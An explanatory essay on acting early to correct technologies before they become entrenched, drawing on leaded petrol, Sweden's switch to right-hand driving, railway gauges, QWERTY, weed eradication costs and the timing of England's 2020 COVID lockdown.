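# Acting early on technologies that become hard to correct

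## What does it mean for the chance of cheap correction to run out?

Some technologies are easy to correct while few people depend on them, but become hard to correct once industries, habits and laws have formed around them. One strategy in technology policy is therefore to change a technology's course early, even though the evidence of harm will still be incomplete. Its advocates have applied it to fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Leaded petrol illustrates the idea well because its record runs for a century, from the first warnings in 1922 to the last sale at a filling station in 2021.

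### A century of leaded petrol

On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel that wastes power. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) dates the first sales to February 1923. In 1922, before sales began, a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads, and the Surgeon General asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this. Thomas Midgley, GM's chief chemist, replied that the company had thought about it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

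In October 1924 five workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week, some of them after violent hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. In 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, took its petrol off the market while the Public Health Service investigated.

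At that moment a permanent ban would have ended a two-year-old product that drivers could no longer buy anyway. Oil companies already sold anti-knock blends containing benzene, and according to a Commerce Department report printed a week before the federal conference of 20 May 1925, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. The cost of switching is less clear. The lead needed to treat a gallon of gasoline cost a penny. In 1921 Midgley had put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, but the Ford Motor Company told a member of the federal inquiry that producers were making alcohol for 10 to 20 cents.

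The inquiry's expert committee had about seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied. It urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating, but the Service never did. For the next forty years, industry paid for essentially all the research. By 1937, at least 70% of American petrol contained lead.

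Independent evidence of the danger built up only in the 1960s and 1970s. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that modern bodies carried hundreds of times more lead than pre-industrial ones. Herbert Needleman's 1979 study of more than 2,000 children linked lead in their milk teeth to lower IQ. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued its first limits on lead in petrol in November 1973, when American petrol used over 200,000 tons of lead a year. Manufacturers fought the rule in court and finally lost in 1976. A much stricter limit took effect in 1986, and EPA (1996) dates the American ban on leaded road fuel to 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021 (UN Environment Programme, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021).

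### What became expensive

The long delay did not leave refineries with a ruinous bill. EPA (1973) expected its first limits to cost the oil industry up to $75 million, under a tenth of a cent per gallon. The 1986 limit cut the permitted lead by about 90%. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated that its refining costs would be $608 million in the first full year, falling to $441 million by 1992, and concluded that refiners could comply with the equipment they had. It put the benefits in that first year at $7.8 billion, or $1.9 billion without the findings on blood pressure, which were very new at the time.

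Correction had also become harder in other ways. The EPA held back from a complete ban in 1985 partly because some older engines might rely on lead to protect their valve seats, a dependence that hardly existed in 1925. The industry had large profits at stake and the means to litigate up to the Supreme Court. Harm had also accumulated. McFarland and colleagues estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, which *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites as damage already incurred. Lead from exhausts will also remain in the soil for centuries.

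A *correction window* is the period in which changing a technology's course still takes little money, time and political effort. The harm done while waiting is a separate matter, because a technology can do steady damage for decades and still be easy to replace. Judged by refinery costs alone, the window for leaded petrol looked at least half open in 1985. Judged by time and effort, it had closed long before, because nearly 24 years passed between the EPA's first health-based proposal, in February 1972, and the end of sales for road use.

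### Knowledge comes late, and so does the bill

The standard account of why societies miss this chance comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The social control of technology* (1980), he started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: somebody must know that the effects exist or will exist, and somebody must be able to change the technology. His *Collingridge dilemma* is that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. Change is easy early on, when nobody knows enough to justify it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

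The two halves have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology's effects show up only as people deploy it at scale and build it into economic and social life. That same spread makes the technology hard to change. So waiting produces information, but usually also *entrenchment*, the build-up of equipment, habits, interests and dependence that makes a technology hard to alter. A government that could study a technology without letting it spread would avoid much of the problem. Drug trials come close to this, but there was no equivalent for a fuel additive on sale in thousands of garages.

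Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the argument around it. Collingridge presented it as a diagnosis of a common difficulty, not as a proof that control must fail. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and denies that it is a true dilemma. Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse.

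Leaded petrol fits the second half of Collingridge's diagnosis better than the first. People in 1925 knew that lead was a poison. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in a speech that April that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". But nobody had proof that small daily doses from exhaust harmed the general public. This kind of ignorance is narrower than the kind Collingridge described, and probably more common.

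The cost of changing a technology's course starts low, climbs as use spreads, and levels off once nearly everyone depends on the technology. Evidence of harm stays weak for years and strengthens once exposure has lasted long enough for somebody to measure the results. If the evidence meets the government's standard of proof while correction is still cheap, the government can wait and learn before correcting. If correction stops being cheap first, a government that insists on proof will pay the high price every time. The strategy of acting early concerns the gap between the date when correction stops being cheap and the date when the proof arrives. For leaded petrol in America, correction stopped being cheap somewhere between the clearance of 1926 and the mid-1930s, and the decisive science came between 1965 and 1979, a gap of roughly thirty to fifty years.

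The lines are a sketch without units, and a government can move the marks. In its 1972 proposal, the EPA read the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* is an insiders' account of how hard it was to find scientists who would back the proposal in public. The appeals court sided with the agency and held that regulation under the Act should come before the harm. If the EPA had waited for Needleman's tooth study, it would have set its first limits at least six years later. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose shifting the evidence line instead, by running behavioural experiments on simulated technologies before the real ones exist. Collingridge had little faith in this sort of prediction, and it has yet to be shown that people in a simulation behave as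 later users will.

A related idea, the *pacing problem*, is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, treat it as a structural weakness of legal institutions that compounds the Collingridge dilemma. Either problem can occur without the other, though the think tank Demos Helsinki treats them as a single issue of timing. A parliament able to pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what to write in the law. Conversely, leaded petrol barely changed in fifty years, so the law had ample time to catch up, yet American regulators acted only after its use was entrenched.

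### Two windows that open at different times

Cheap correction also requires a government that is willing to act. The American political scientist John Kingdon used the term *policy window* for a short period in which a new law or rule becomes possible because public concern about a problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. A sudden and visible event such as an accident, called a *focusing event*, often opens one. Because the policy window depends on politics and the correction window on the state of the technology, the two may not be open at the same time.

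Britain had a policy window for removing lead from petrol in 1983. In 1981 the health and environment ministries had lost an argument inside the government, which agreed to reduce the lead but did not propose to remove it. A well-funded campaign then won public support. When a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol for new cars in April 1983, with a general election close, ministers accepted within half an hour of publication. Germany wanted catalytic converters on cars because its forests were dying, and lead ruins converters, so it backed the British request in Brussels. A European directive followed in 1985. Nigel Haigh, in his panel for Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls it pure chance that the British concern about lead and the German concern about forests arose together. These favourable political conditions came about half a century too late to keep lead out of European petrol.

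Both windows were open in 1925. The refinery deaths had put lead on the front pages, cities had banned it, the seller had suspended sales, and few engines needed it. In the strategy, "well-timed" means acting while a change is both cheap to make and politically possible. If only the correction window is open, officials can still fund research and draft rules so that a proposal is ready when attention comes. If only the policy window is open, they can pass a law, but the change will be expensive. The 1926 committee had both windows open and missed the opportunity, mostly because it asked whether seven months of data showed harm and gave little weight to how much harder the question would be to reopen.

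### Three claims that could be false

The strategy of acting early depends on three factual claims: correction gets harder over time, decisive evidence comes too late, and governments can act early without making matters worse. Any of these may be true for one technology and false for another.

Rising cost is the easiest to test in principle, because one can price the same correction at two dates and see whether the later one costs more. Cases where it cost the same or less would count against the claim, and leaded petrol provides some. Germany's phase-out seems to have had insignificant macroeconomic costs, although people at the time expected large ones. The cost can even fall. When GM, which had introduced lead into petrol, decided in 1970 to fit catalytic converters, it needed the lead removed, and much of the political resistance disappeared. Predictions made during a dispute are poor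 evidence either way, and much weaker than the bills people actually paid. In 1973 an industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA's estimate was 30,000.

The claim that decisive evidence comes too late would fail if, for most technologies, it arrived while change was still easy. The claim would also weaken if the evidence could have come early but nobody looked for it, because the remedy would then be independent research rather than action on weaker evidence. This makes leaded petrol an awkward example for the strategy. The 1926 committee relied on a "very tentative" estimate of street exposure, drawn from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik reports that independent measurements in the 1960s found far higher concentrations. Although some effects of low doses took decades and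 better instruments to detect, measuring the lead in the air of a busy street probably required neither.

Early measures count as evidence against the claim that early action is safe if they blocked something useful, pushed people towards a worse substitute or gave a hazard official approval. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 might have led refiners to use benzene, which was later found to cause cancer. The government's actual response was arguably worse than doing nothing. The Public Health Service recommended a ceiling on lead content that Ethyl accepted at once, which took away the pressure for binding rules, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it called "entirely safe" for the public. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for new technologies can lock early assumptions into law. Famous cases of neglect can't show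 how often early action does harm, because cases like leaded petrol are famous for the harm that followed inaction. A fair count would have to include false alarms and early rules that people later regretted, which are much harder to find in the histories.

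## What makes correcting a technology more expensive as time passes?

Correcting a technology can take money, time and political effort, and each can change without the others. Removing lead from American petrol, for example, stayed cheap for refiners long after it had become slow and contentious for regulators. Six mechanisms can make correction harder as time passes. A government can undo some of them just by giving enough notice, while others are close to permanent.

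### Equipment that still works

The money a company has spent on a machine is a *sunk cost*, which it cannot recover by switching the machine off. The owner therefore compares only the running costs of the old machine with the full price of a new one, so keeping an inferior machine can be cheaper for years. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, points out that this effect lasts only as long as the machine does. Correcting the technology sooner means scrapping or rebuilding machines that still work, which costs more as the number in use grows. In power stations and buildings, the effect is part of what climate researchers call carbon lock-in.

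Sweden drove on the left while the rest of the European mainland drove on the right, and the estimated cost of switching rose over the years. The Swedish government's bill to parliament (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963) lists estimates of 16 million kronor for a switch in 1943, 27 million for 1946, 215 million for 1959 and 340 million for the mid-1960s. The bill used a figure of about 400 million. Buses made up about half of the 340 million, because practically all of them had doors on what would become the wrong side. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the committees may not have counted the same things, so the real increase was smaller than it looks.

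Long notice can avoid much of this cost. In July 1963 the British transport minister, Ernest Marples, gave parliament tentative estimates of what the same switch would cost in Britain: £200 million with five years' warning, £100 million with ten and £35 million with fifteen (Hansard 1963). He did not explain the difference, but it is probably because owners with long notice replace their vehicles on the usual schedule with ones that suit the new rule. The Swedish planners likewise expected that most buses built after a decision to switch would have doors on both sides. Two signs of how strong the mechanism is for a given technology are how many years of service the existing stock has left and whether people are still buying equipment that only fits the old system.

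### Standards that each user keeps because the others do

Replacing worn-out parts does not make a technology easier to correct if each new part has to fit the parts around it. George Stephenson, who built early British railways, took a track width, or gauge, of 4 feet 8½ inches from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. None of the track or rolling stock from his time is still in use, but more than half of the world's railways keep his gauge because new track and rolling stock have to work with the existing equipment. According to Puffert, many railway engineers today think the gauge is too narrow but still would not pay to change it. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

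The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model, first circulating it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then publishing it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Half lean towards A and half towards B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

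Puffert illustrates the model with numbers. With no earlier adopters, a buyer who leans towards B gets 10 units of benefit from B and 8 from A. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add one unit to its payoff. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, this buyer compares 8 + *a*/10 with 10 + *b*/10, and picks A once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. From then on everybody picks A, so its lead can only grow. Chance decides which technology gets far enough ahead first. In a 1983 paper, Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road might help settle which side everyone ends up using.

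The same arithmetic gives the price of correction. When A is 20 ahead, a government that wants B to succeed can win over a buyer who leans towards B for almost nothing. At a lead of 50 it must pay 3 units per buyer, and at a lead of 100 it must pay 8. Paying only these buyers stops the lead from growing but doesn't reduce it, because the other half of the buyers still choose A. At a lead of 100, winning them over too takes 12 units each.

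Arthur also argued that the worse technology can win. Suppose that A is initially worth 10 to a buyer and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Buyers who consider only the current value all choose A. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had chosen it instead.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David proposed a famous real-world example, the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists knew, and learners chose the layout that offices had. David argued that the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was better, but that the market was already locked in to QWERTY.

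Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard example and the theory. In 1990 they showed that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most, too little to justify retraining typists. In 1995 they replied to Arthur's model that buyers and sellers can look ahead. The owner of technology B can sell it below cost at first and recover the money once B is ahead. An inferior standard should then survive only where switching would cost more than it gains, which makes keeping it sensible. They knew of no proven case of an inferior standard that people could have profitably corrected. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the argument in an American magazine, accepts that the past influences the future but disputes the stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit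 them. Laboratory work also supports their view. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments in 2009 and, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product.

Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis are right about the cost of switching but never answered David's account of the typing schools. He cites the ergonomist Donald Norman, who puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%. On any of these figures, David's example is mild.

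Sceptics dispute the claim that markets settle on the wrong technology, and so far they have the stronger case. But both sides largely agree that a settled technology is expensive to change. The sceptics themselves argue that QWERTY survives because retraining costs more than it is worth. Their evidence is a good reason not to assume that an entrenched technology is a bad one. It is less reassuring about harm to outsiders, because looking ahead only helps if the people who would gain from a switch are also the ones choosing. Leaded petrol, for example, gave the drivers who bought it smoother engines but exposed other people's children to lead.

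Newcomers may adopt a technology they would not have picked on its merits because they need to be compatible with its existing users. New railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers wanted a different one. Replacing an established technology requires many users to switch together. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but once long-distance traffic grew, companies settled on one fairly quickly through mergers and agreements. Spain still has its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

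### People who earn a living from it

People who earn wages or profits from a technology know exactly what they would lose if it were corrected. The people a correction would protect often don't know they are at risk, especially if the harm is years away. The first group therefore has more reason to form an association, hire lawyers and attend hearings, and it can afford more of this as sales grow. Leaded petrol had no sales to pay for lawyers in 1922, but by the 1970s its makers were able to fight the EPA in court for years.

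Consultation papers record who objects to a change and on what terms. When Sweden consulted on a switch to driving on the right in the mid-1950s, the associations of taxi, lorry and bus owners opposed it, but said they would not obstruct it if the money came from somewhere other than vehicle taxes. A government can often resolve opposition of that kind by paying, which turns a political cost into a financial one. The bill by Kungl. Maj:t only partly met the owners' terms, because it offered compensation for costs directly tied to the switch but raised the money through a special tax on vehicles. Organised interests can also change sides, as GM did on leaded petrol in 1970.

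Ordinary habit can be a bigger obstacle than any industry association. In a referendum in October 1955, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, and bus owners were far too few to account for that result. Parliament decided to switch to the right eight years later anyway, without a second referendum.

### More owners to bind

Correcting a technology becomes more expensive as more people own it, because regulators have to reach, inspect and perhaps compensate each owner. The problem is worse when the benefit comes only after most owners have complied, because those who comply first pay without getting anything in return until then.

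British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, many of them owned by collieries and other private owners. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that large modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required it to either haul private wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. Britain replaced the wagons only after nationalising both the railways and the mines. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons, arguing that they allowed small deliveries close to the customer. Scott answers that few coal users benefited from this.

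Farmers can face the same problem even when no law prevents them from switching methods. Some want to control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from neighbours' fields kills the predators, so the method works only if the whole neighbourhood adopts it.

The cost of correcting a technology depends on how many separate owners it has and what share of them must comply before anyone gains. Nationalisation was a drastic remedy that cut the number of owners to one. A cheaper remedy is to apply the rule where there are still few owners. The EPA put its lead limits on refiners, so it did not have to enforce them on millions of drivers.

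### Knowledge that stays learned

Correcting a technology becomes more expensive as engineers gain experience with it and not with the alternatives. Governments can scrap equipment and buy out owners, but the gap in experience remains. Most nuclear power stations, for example, use light-water reactors, a design that engineers adapted from submarine power plants. In Cowan's account, which Puffert summarises, the design was rushed into civilian use during the Cold War because demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more politically than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then learned more about light-water reactors with each new plant but nothing about the alternatives, some of which might have turned out better with as much development. Anyone who later wanted to switch designs had to pay for decades of missed development.

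A technology also becomes harder to correct once knowledge of how to make it spreads beyond its inventors, because a ban cannot withdraw that knowledge. How much this matters depends on what else the technology requires. The discovery that lead stops engine knock was public in the 1920s, but a ban could still have worked because leaded petrol also needed a chemical plant and a chain of garages. If knowledge is the only scarce ingredient, a government has nothing else to control. A useful indicator is how many people outside the original group can reproduce the technology, and with what equipment. This is the least reversible of the six mechanisms because written instructions last, even though practical skill fades when specialists retire without training successors.

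### Services that cannot stop

Once hospitals, transport or payments run on a technology, whoever corrects it has to keep the service going in the meantime, and for a while that means paying for two systems. Under the Swedish bus plan, buses would be off the road while workshops moved their doors, but passengers would still need to get to work. The planners therefore wanted a reserve on top of the 6,700 buses in service, made up of old vehicles kept past retirement and new ones bought early. They also meant to run 2,800 buses with their doors on the wrong side, for up to two years before the switch and a year after it. Rebuilding was the largest part of the bus bill, followed by the capital cost of buying or scrapping vehicles ahead of schedule.

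Dependence also spreads between services. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which cause more power cuts. In a network like that, nobody can be sure in advance what else will fail when one part is switched off. A practical test of dependence is how long users could manage without the technology and whether a substitute is ready. Dependence is quite reversible where a second system can run alongside the first, though this means paying for both.

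### Weeds in California

Hardly anyone has measured what the same correction costs at many stages of spread. Invasive plants are an exception, because California kept records of its attempts to eradicate them. In a chapter of *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn analysed these records for 53 infestations of 18 species that the state had targeted between 1972 and 2000. The state counted an infestation as eradicated when inspectors had found no plants on the original site for three years in a row.

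| Area when first mapped (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Mean work hours, eradicated | Mean work hours so far, under way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

The eradication success rate falls from 87% for the smallest patches to zero for the largest. At the chapter's figure of $96 per work hour, which includes travel, herbicide and equipment, clearing one of the smallest patches cost about $6,000. The four largest infestations had each cost about $4.1 million without being eradicated. Below one hectare, the table shows 16 successes out of 22, so the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) is too generous in its summary that eradication at that size was almost always possible.

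Rejmánek and Pitcairn found that the hours rose with area even within single species, so tougher species alone don't explain why large infestations took more work. They also found that successful projects took fewer hours than ongoing ones in every size class, so the successes did not come from greater effort.

The table also compares different infestations at one point each instead of following them as they grew, so it measures the effect of size. It shows the effect of delay only if the large patches were once small ones that somebody could have found. Projects listed as "still under way" have not necessarily failed. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, the weeds were thinly scattered and workers had to treat less than one hectare. Effort per hectare was also lower for larger infestations, falling from 792 hours to 16 among the unfinished projects, so total effort rose much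 more slowly than area.

Large infestations can sometimes be cleared. An Australian programme cleared the weed *Bassia scoparia* from 98% of the affected properties, 3,277 hectares in all, in eight years. It took 15,536 work hours, fewer than the average unfinished Californian project of 101–1,000 hectares had already used.

The Californian weed figures illustrate how much spread alone can raise the cost of removal. A technology may also have a trade association, a shared standard and hospitals that depend on it, which could raise the cost further. On the other hand, its owners respond to taxes and court orders, which could lower it. The figures can't be used to predict the cost curve of any technology, but they make it plausible that removing one late can cost several hundred times as much as removing it early.

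### What makes correction cheaper

The best evidence in the bill by Kungl. Maj:t suggests that a short delay would have changed the cost of Sweden's switch to right-hand driving very little. An inquiry in 1961 put the cost at 333 million kronor for 1965, 340 million for 1966 and 339 million for 1967. It used one method and one price level for all three years, which makes its figures a fairer test than the long series that starts at 16 million. The Swedish association that defended left-hand driving doubted that delay would raise the cost, because it expected new motorways and junctions on separate levels to make a later switch easier. Many county boards said the opposite, but the inquiry's figures support neither side. Buses and roads became more expensive with each year of delay, but correction gets cheaper when a substitute is already replacing the old equipment. Stockholm was closing its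 tramways anyway, and a switch in 1967 could coincide with the closure, which halved the city's tram bill from 14 million to 7 million.

Better tools can make it possible to correct a problem that had seemed too late to fix. By 2002 conservationists in New Zealand were removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares. According to Veitch and Clout, those islands were more than a thousand times larger than the first ones cleared of the species some forty years before. The methods had improved, though the rats were no easier to kill. A government that judged a large island hopeless in the 1960s would have been right at the time, but its judgment would no longer have held a generation later.

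Growing wealth also makes a correction easier to afford, because a bill that doubles while national income triples takes a smaller share of that income. In Sweden, the growth in traffic that made the switch more expensive also supplied more vehicle owners to share the tax. The benefits of a correction can grow along with its cost, as they did in Sweden. Motor vehicles crossed the Swedish border about 865,000 times in 1952 and 3.7 million times in 1960, and each crossing put somebody on the unfamiliar side of the road.

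Whether correction becomes more expensive over time therefore has to be established for each technology. A fair comparison of early and late costs must adjust for inflation and assume the same period of notice. The notice period matters a great deal because, on Marples's figures, a switch with five years' warning cost nearly six times as much as one with fifteen.

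## Why can it become too late before the problem looks urgent?

A problem that doubles at regular intervals stays small for most of its history and then becomes large within a few doublings. Suppose it doubles every *d* months, draws public notice at size *V*, and is cheap to contain only below size *C*. The correction window closes at *C*, while a policy window opens at roughly *V*. After *t* months of public attention, the problem has size V × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives the time between notice and limit:

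warning time = d × log2(C/V)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, and each one takes *d* months.

Policy takes time as well. If a government needs *L* months to write a measure, pass it and enforce it, the problem doubles L/d times in the meantime. The work therefore has to begin by the time the problem reaches this size:

starting size = C × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a harm doubles every 3 months, draws notice at a size of 20, and is easy to contain below 100. It grows from 20 to 100 in about 2.3 doublings, which gives about 7 months of warning. If a policy takes 24 months to put into effect, the harm doubles eight times in the meantime, so work must begin when the harm is at 100/256, or 0.39. That is about a fiftieth of the size that draws notice, and the harm reaches it 17 months before anyone notices. If the government starts only when the harm draws notice, the harm will have reached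 5,120 by the time the policy takes effect, about 51 times the limit.

Slower growth or a faster government changes the answer a great deal. The table keeps *V* at 20 and *C* at 100.

| Doubling time (months) | Policy lag (months) | Warning time (months) | Size at which work must begin | Size when the policy takes effect, if work begins at notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24 | 7 | 0.39 | 5,120 |
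| 3 | 12 | 7 | 6.25 | 320 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 80 |
| 6 | 24 | 14 | 6.25 | 320 |
| 12 | 24 | 28 | 25 | 80 |

Waiting until the public notices the problem is good enough if the policy takes six months, or if the problem takes a year to double. With a 24-month lag, the cutoff is a doubling time of a little over ten months. If the problem grows more slowly than that, a government that reacts only to visible trouble will still act in time.

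Better monitoring gains little time when a problem grows fast. If inspectors notice the problem at 10 instead of 20, they gain one doubling time, which is a year for a problem that doubles annually but only three months for one that doubles every three months. Cutting a month from the policy lag gains a month at any growth rate. For a fast-growing problem, drafting rules in advance is therefore usually worth more than slightly better statistics.

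### Misjudging how much time is left

In the example, the problem took 13 months to grow from 1 to 20. Someone who expected it to keep growing by the same average amount each month would predict that it would take another four and a half years to reach 100, but it takes only seven months. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate compounding *exponential growth bias*.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people judge exponential growth in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

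Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast had more success with instructions in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), which reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020, while the virus was spreading fast. Participants tended to see its growth as linear. Telling them to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing. The bias probably explains why the public resists early measures better than it explains why governments act late, since ministers have advisers who can calculate the growth for them.

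### England in March 2020

The first wave of COVID-19 is a good test of the arithmetic because the virus spread fast and researchers measured it closely. The British government asked people to limit their social contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found that confirmed cases in England had been growing by about 21% a day, doubling every 3.6 days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies cases by 3.8.

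Their deliberately simple method split the wave into three periods, with daily growth factors of about 1.21 before the measures took effect, 1.06 under social distancing and 0.96 under lockdown. They moved the changes between these periods a week or two earlier and simulated each version 100,000 times. With both changes a week earlier, England would have had 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. It could also have reached the same low level of new cases after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69.

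Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions*, built a far more detailed model, with separate age groups, hospitals and care homes in each of seven regions, and fitted it to deaths, tests, admissions and blood surveys. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later would have raised them to about 132,800. Changing the end date would have had a much smaller effect. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

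Modelling of the US epidemic gave a similar result. Pei and colleagues, whose 2020 estimate Arnold and colleagues cite, used reported cases and data on people's movements to estimate how fast the virus spread in 3,142 counties from mid-March. They then simulated the epidemic with the same sequence of transmission rates starting a week earlier. In the simulation, this avoided 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May, and starting two weeks earlier avoided 89%.

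In November 2025, Baroness Hallett, the chair of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, judged the response "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. Her *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* cites the English modelling, in which a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. She also found that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or, conceivably, avoided. Two of the inquiry's findings correspond to terms in the formula. No government in the UK had planned for a possible lockdown, which lengthened the policy lag. Weak testing also hid the spread until about 13 March, when it became clear that true cases were several times the earlier estimate, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. At England's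 rate of growth, a fourfold undercount hides two doublings, or about a week of spread.

### What the 23,000 figure can bear

In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry's executive summary used the 23,000 figure (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The summary overstated the certainty by saying that modelling "established" the effect. It also described the 23,000 as the effect of an earlier lockdown, although the model had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier too. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. But he kept the finding that the lockdown should have come a week sooner, which he said rested on the whole of the evidence.

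A deeper objection is that a society's behaviour can't be shifted by a week as neatly as it can in a model. A writer for UnHerd pointed out that a simple doubling model of this kind assumes everything else would also have happened a week earlier. Many people had already changed their habits before the lockdown order. If they were reacting to news of deaths, an earlier order would not have brought that reaction forward. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, raised a related problem with the American model. The model lumps all the measures together, so it can't show which of them mattered, and its results apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas.

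Some statisticians doubt that the lockdown caused infections to fall. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, replicated the detailed English model and criticised its assumptions. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, used dates of death to estimate when people were infected in ten European countries. They found that infections in England were probably already falling when the lockdown began, and that only two lockdowns across the ten countries coincided with the peak in infections. They add that a fall in infections after a lockdown is weak evidence that the lockdown caused it, because governments impose lockdowns only while cases are rising and every wave eventually falls.

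This seriously challenges the claim that England needed a lockdown, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim that timing mattered. If milder measures and private caution turned the wave, then starting them earlier would have saved lives, with less harm than a lockdown. All the estimates stop in the early summer of 2020, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner, so some of the deaths avoided might only have been postponed. The estimates also leave out the harm done by the restrictions. Wood and colleagues estimate that, for each year of life saved, Britain's whole response cost more than ten times the £30,000 that the health service usually accepts for a new drug.

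The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Acting one week earlier saves 23,000 lives in one model and 34,000 in another, although their end dates differ by a month. In both models, a short delay during fast growth leads to many more deaths.

### Harm that arrives late or spreads thin

The formula holds only if people can see the problem at its current size. When harm takes time to appear, they see the problem as it was earlier, when it was smaller. If the delay is *m* months, the warning time falls to d × log2(C/V) − m. In the example, a seven-month delay would leave no warning time.

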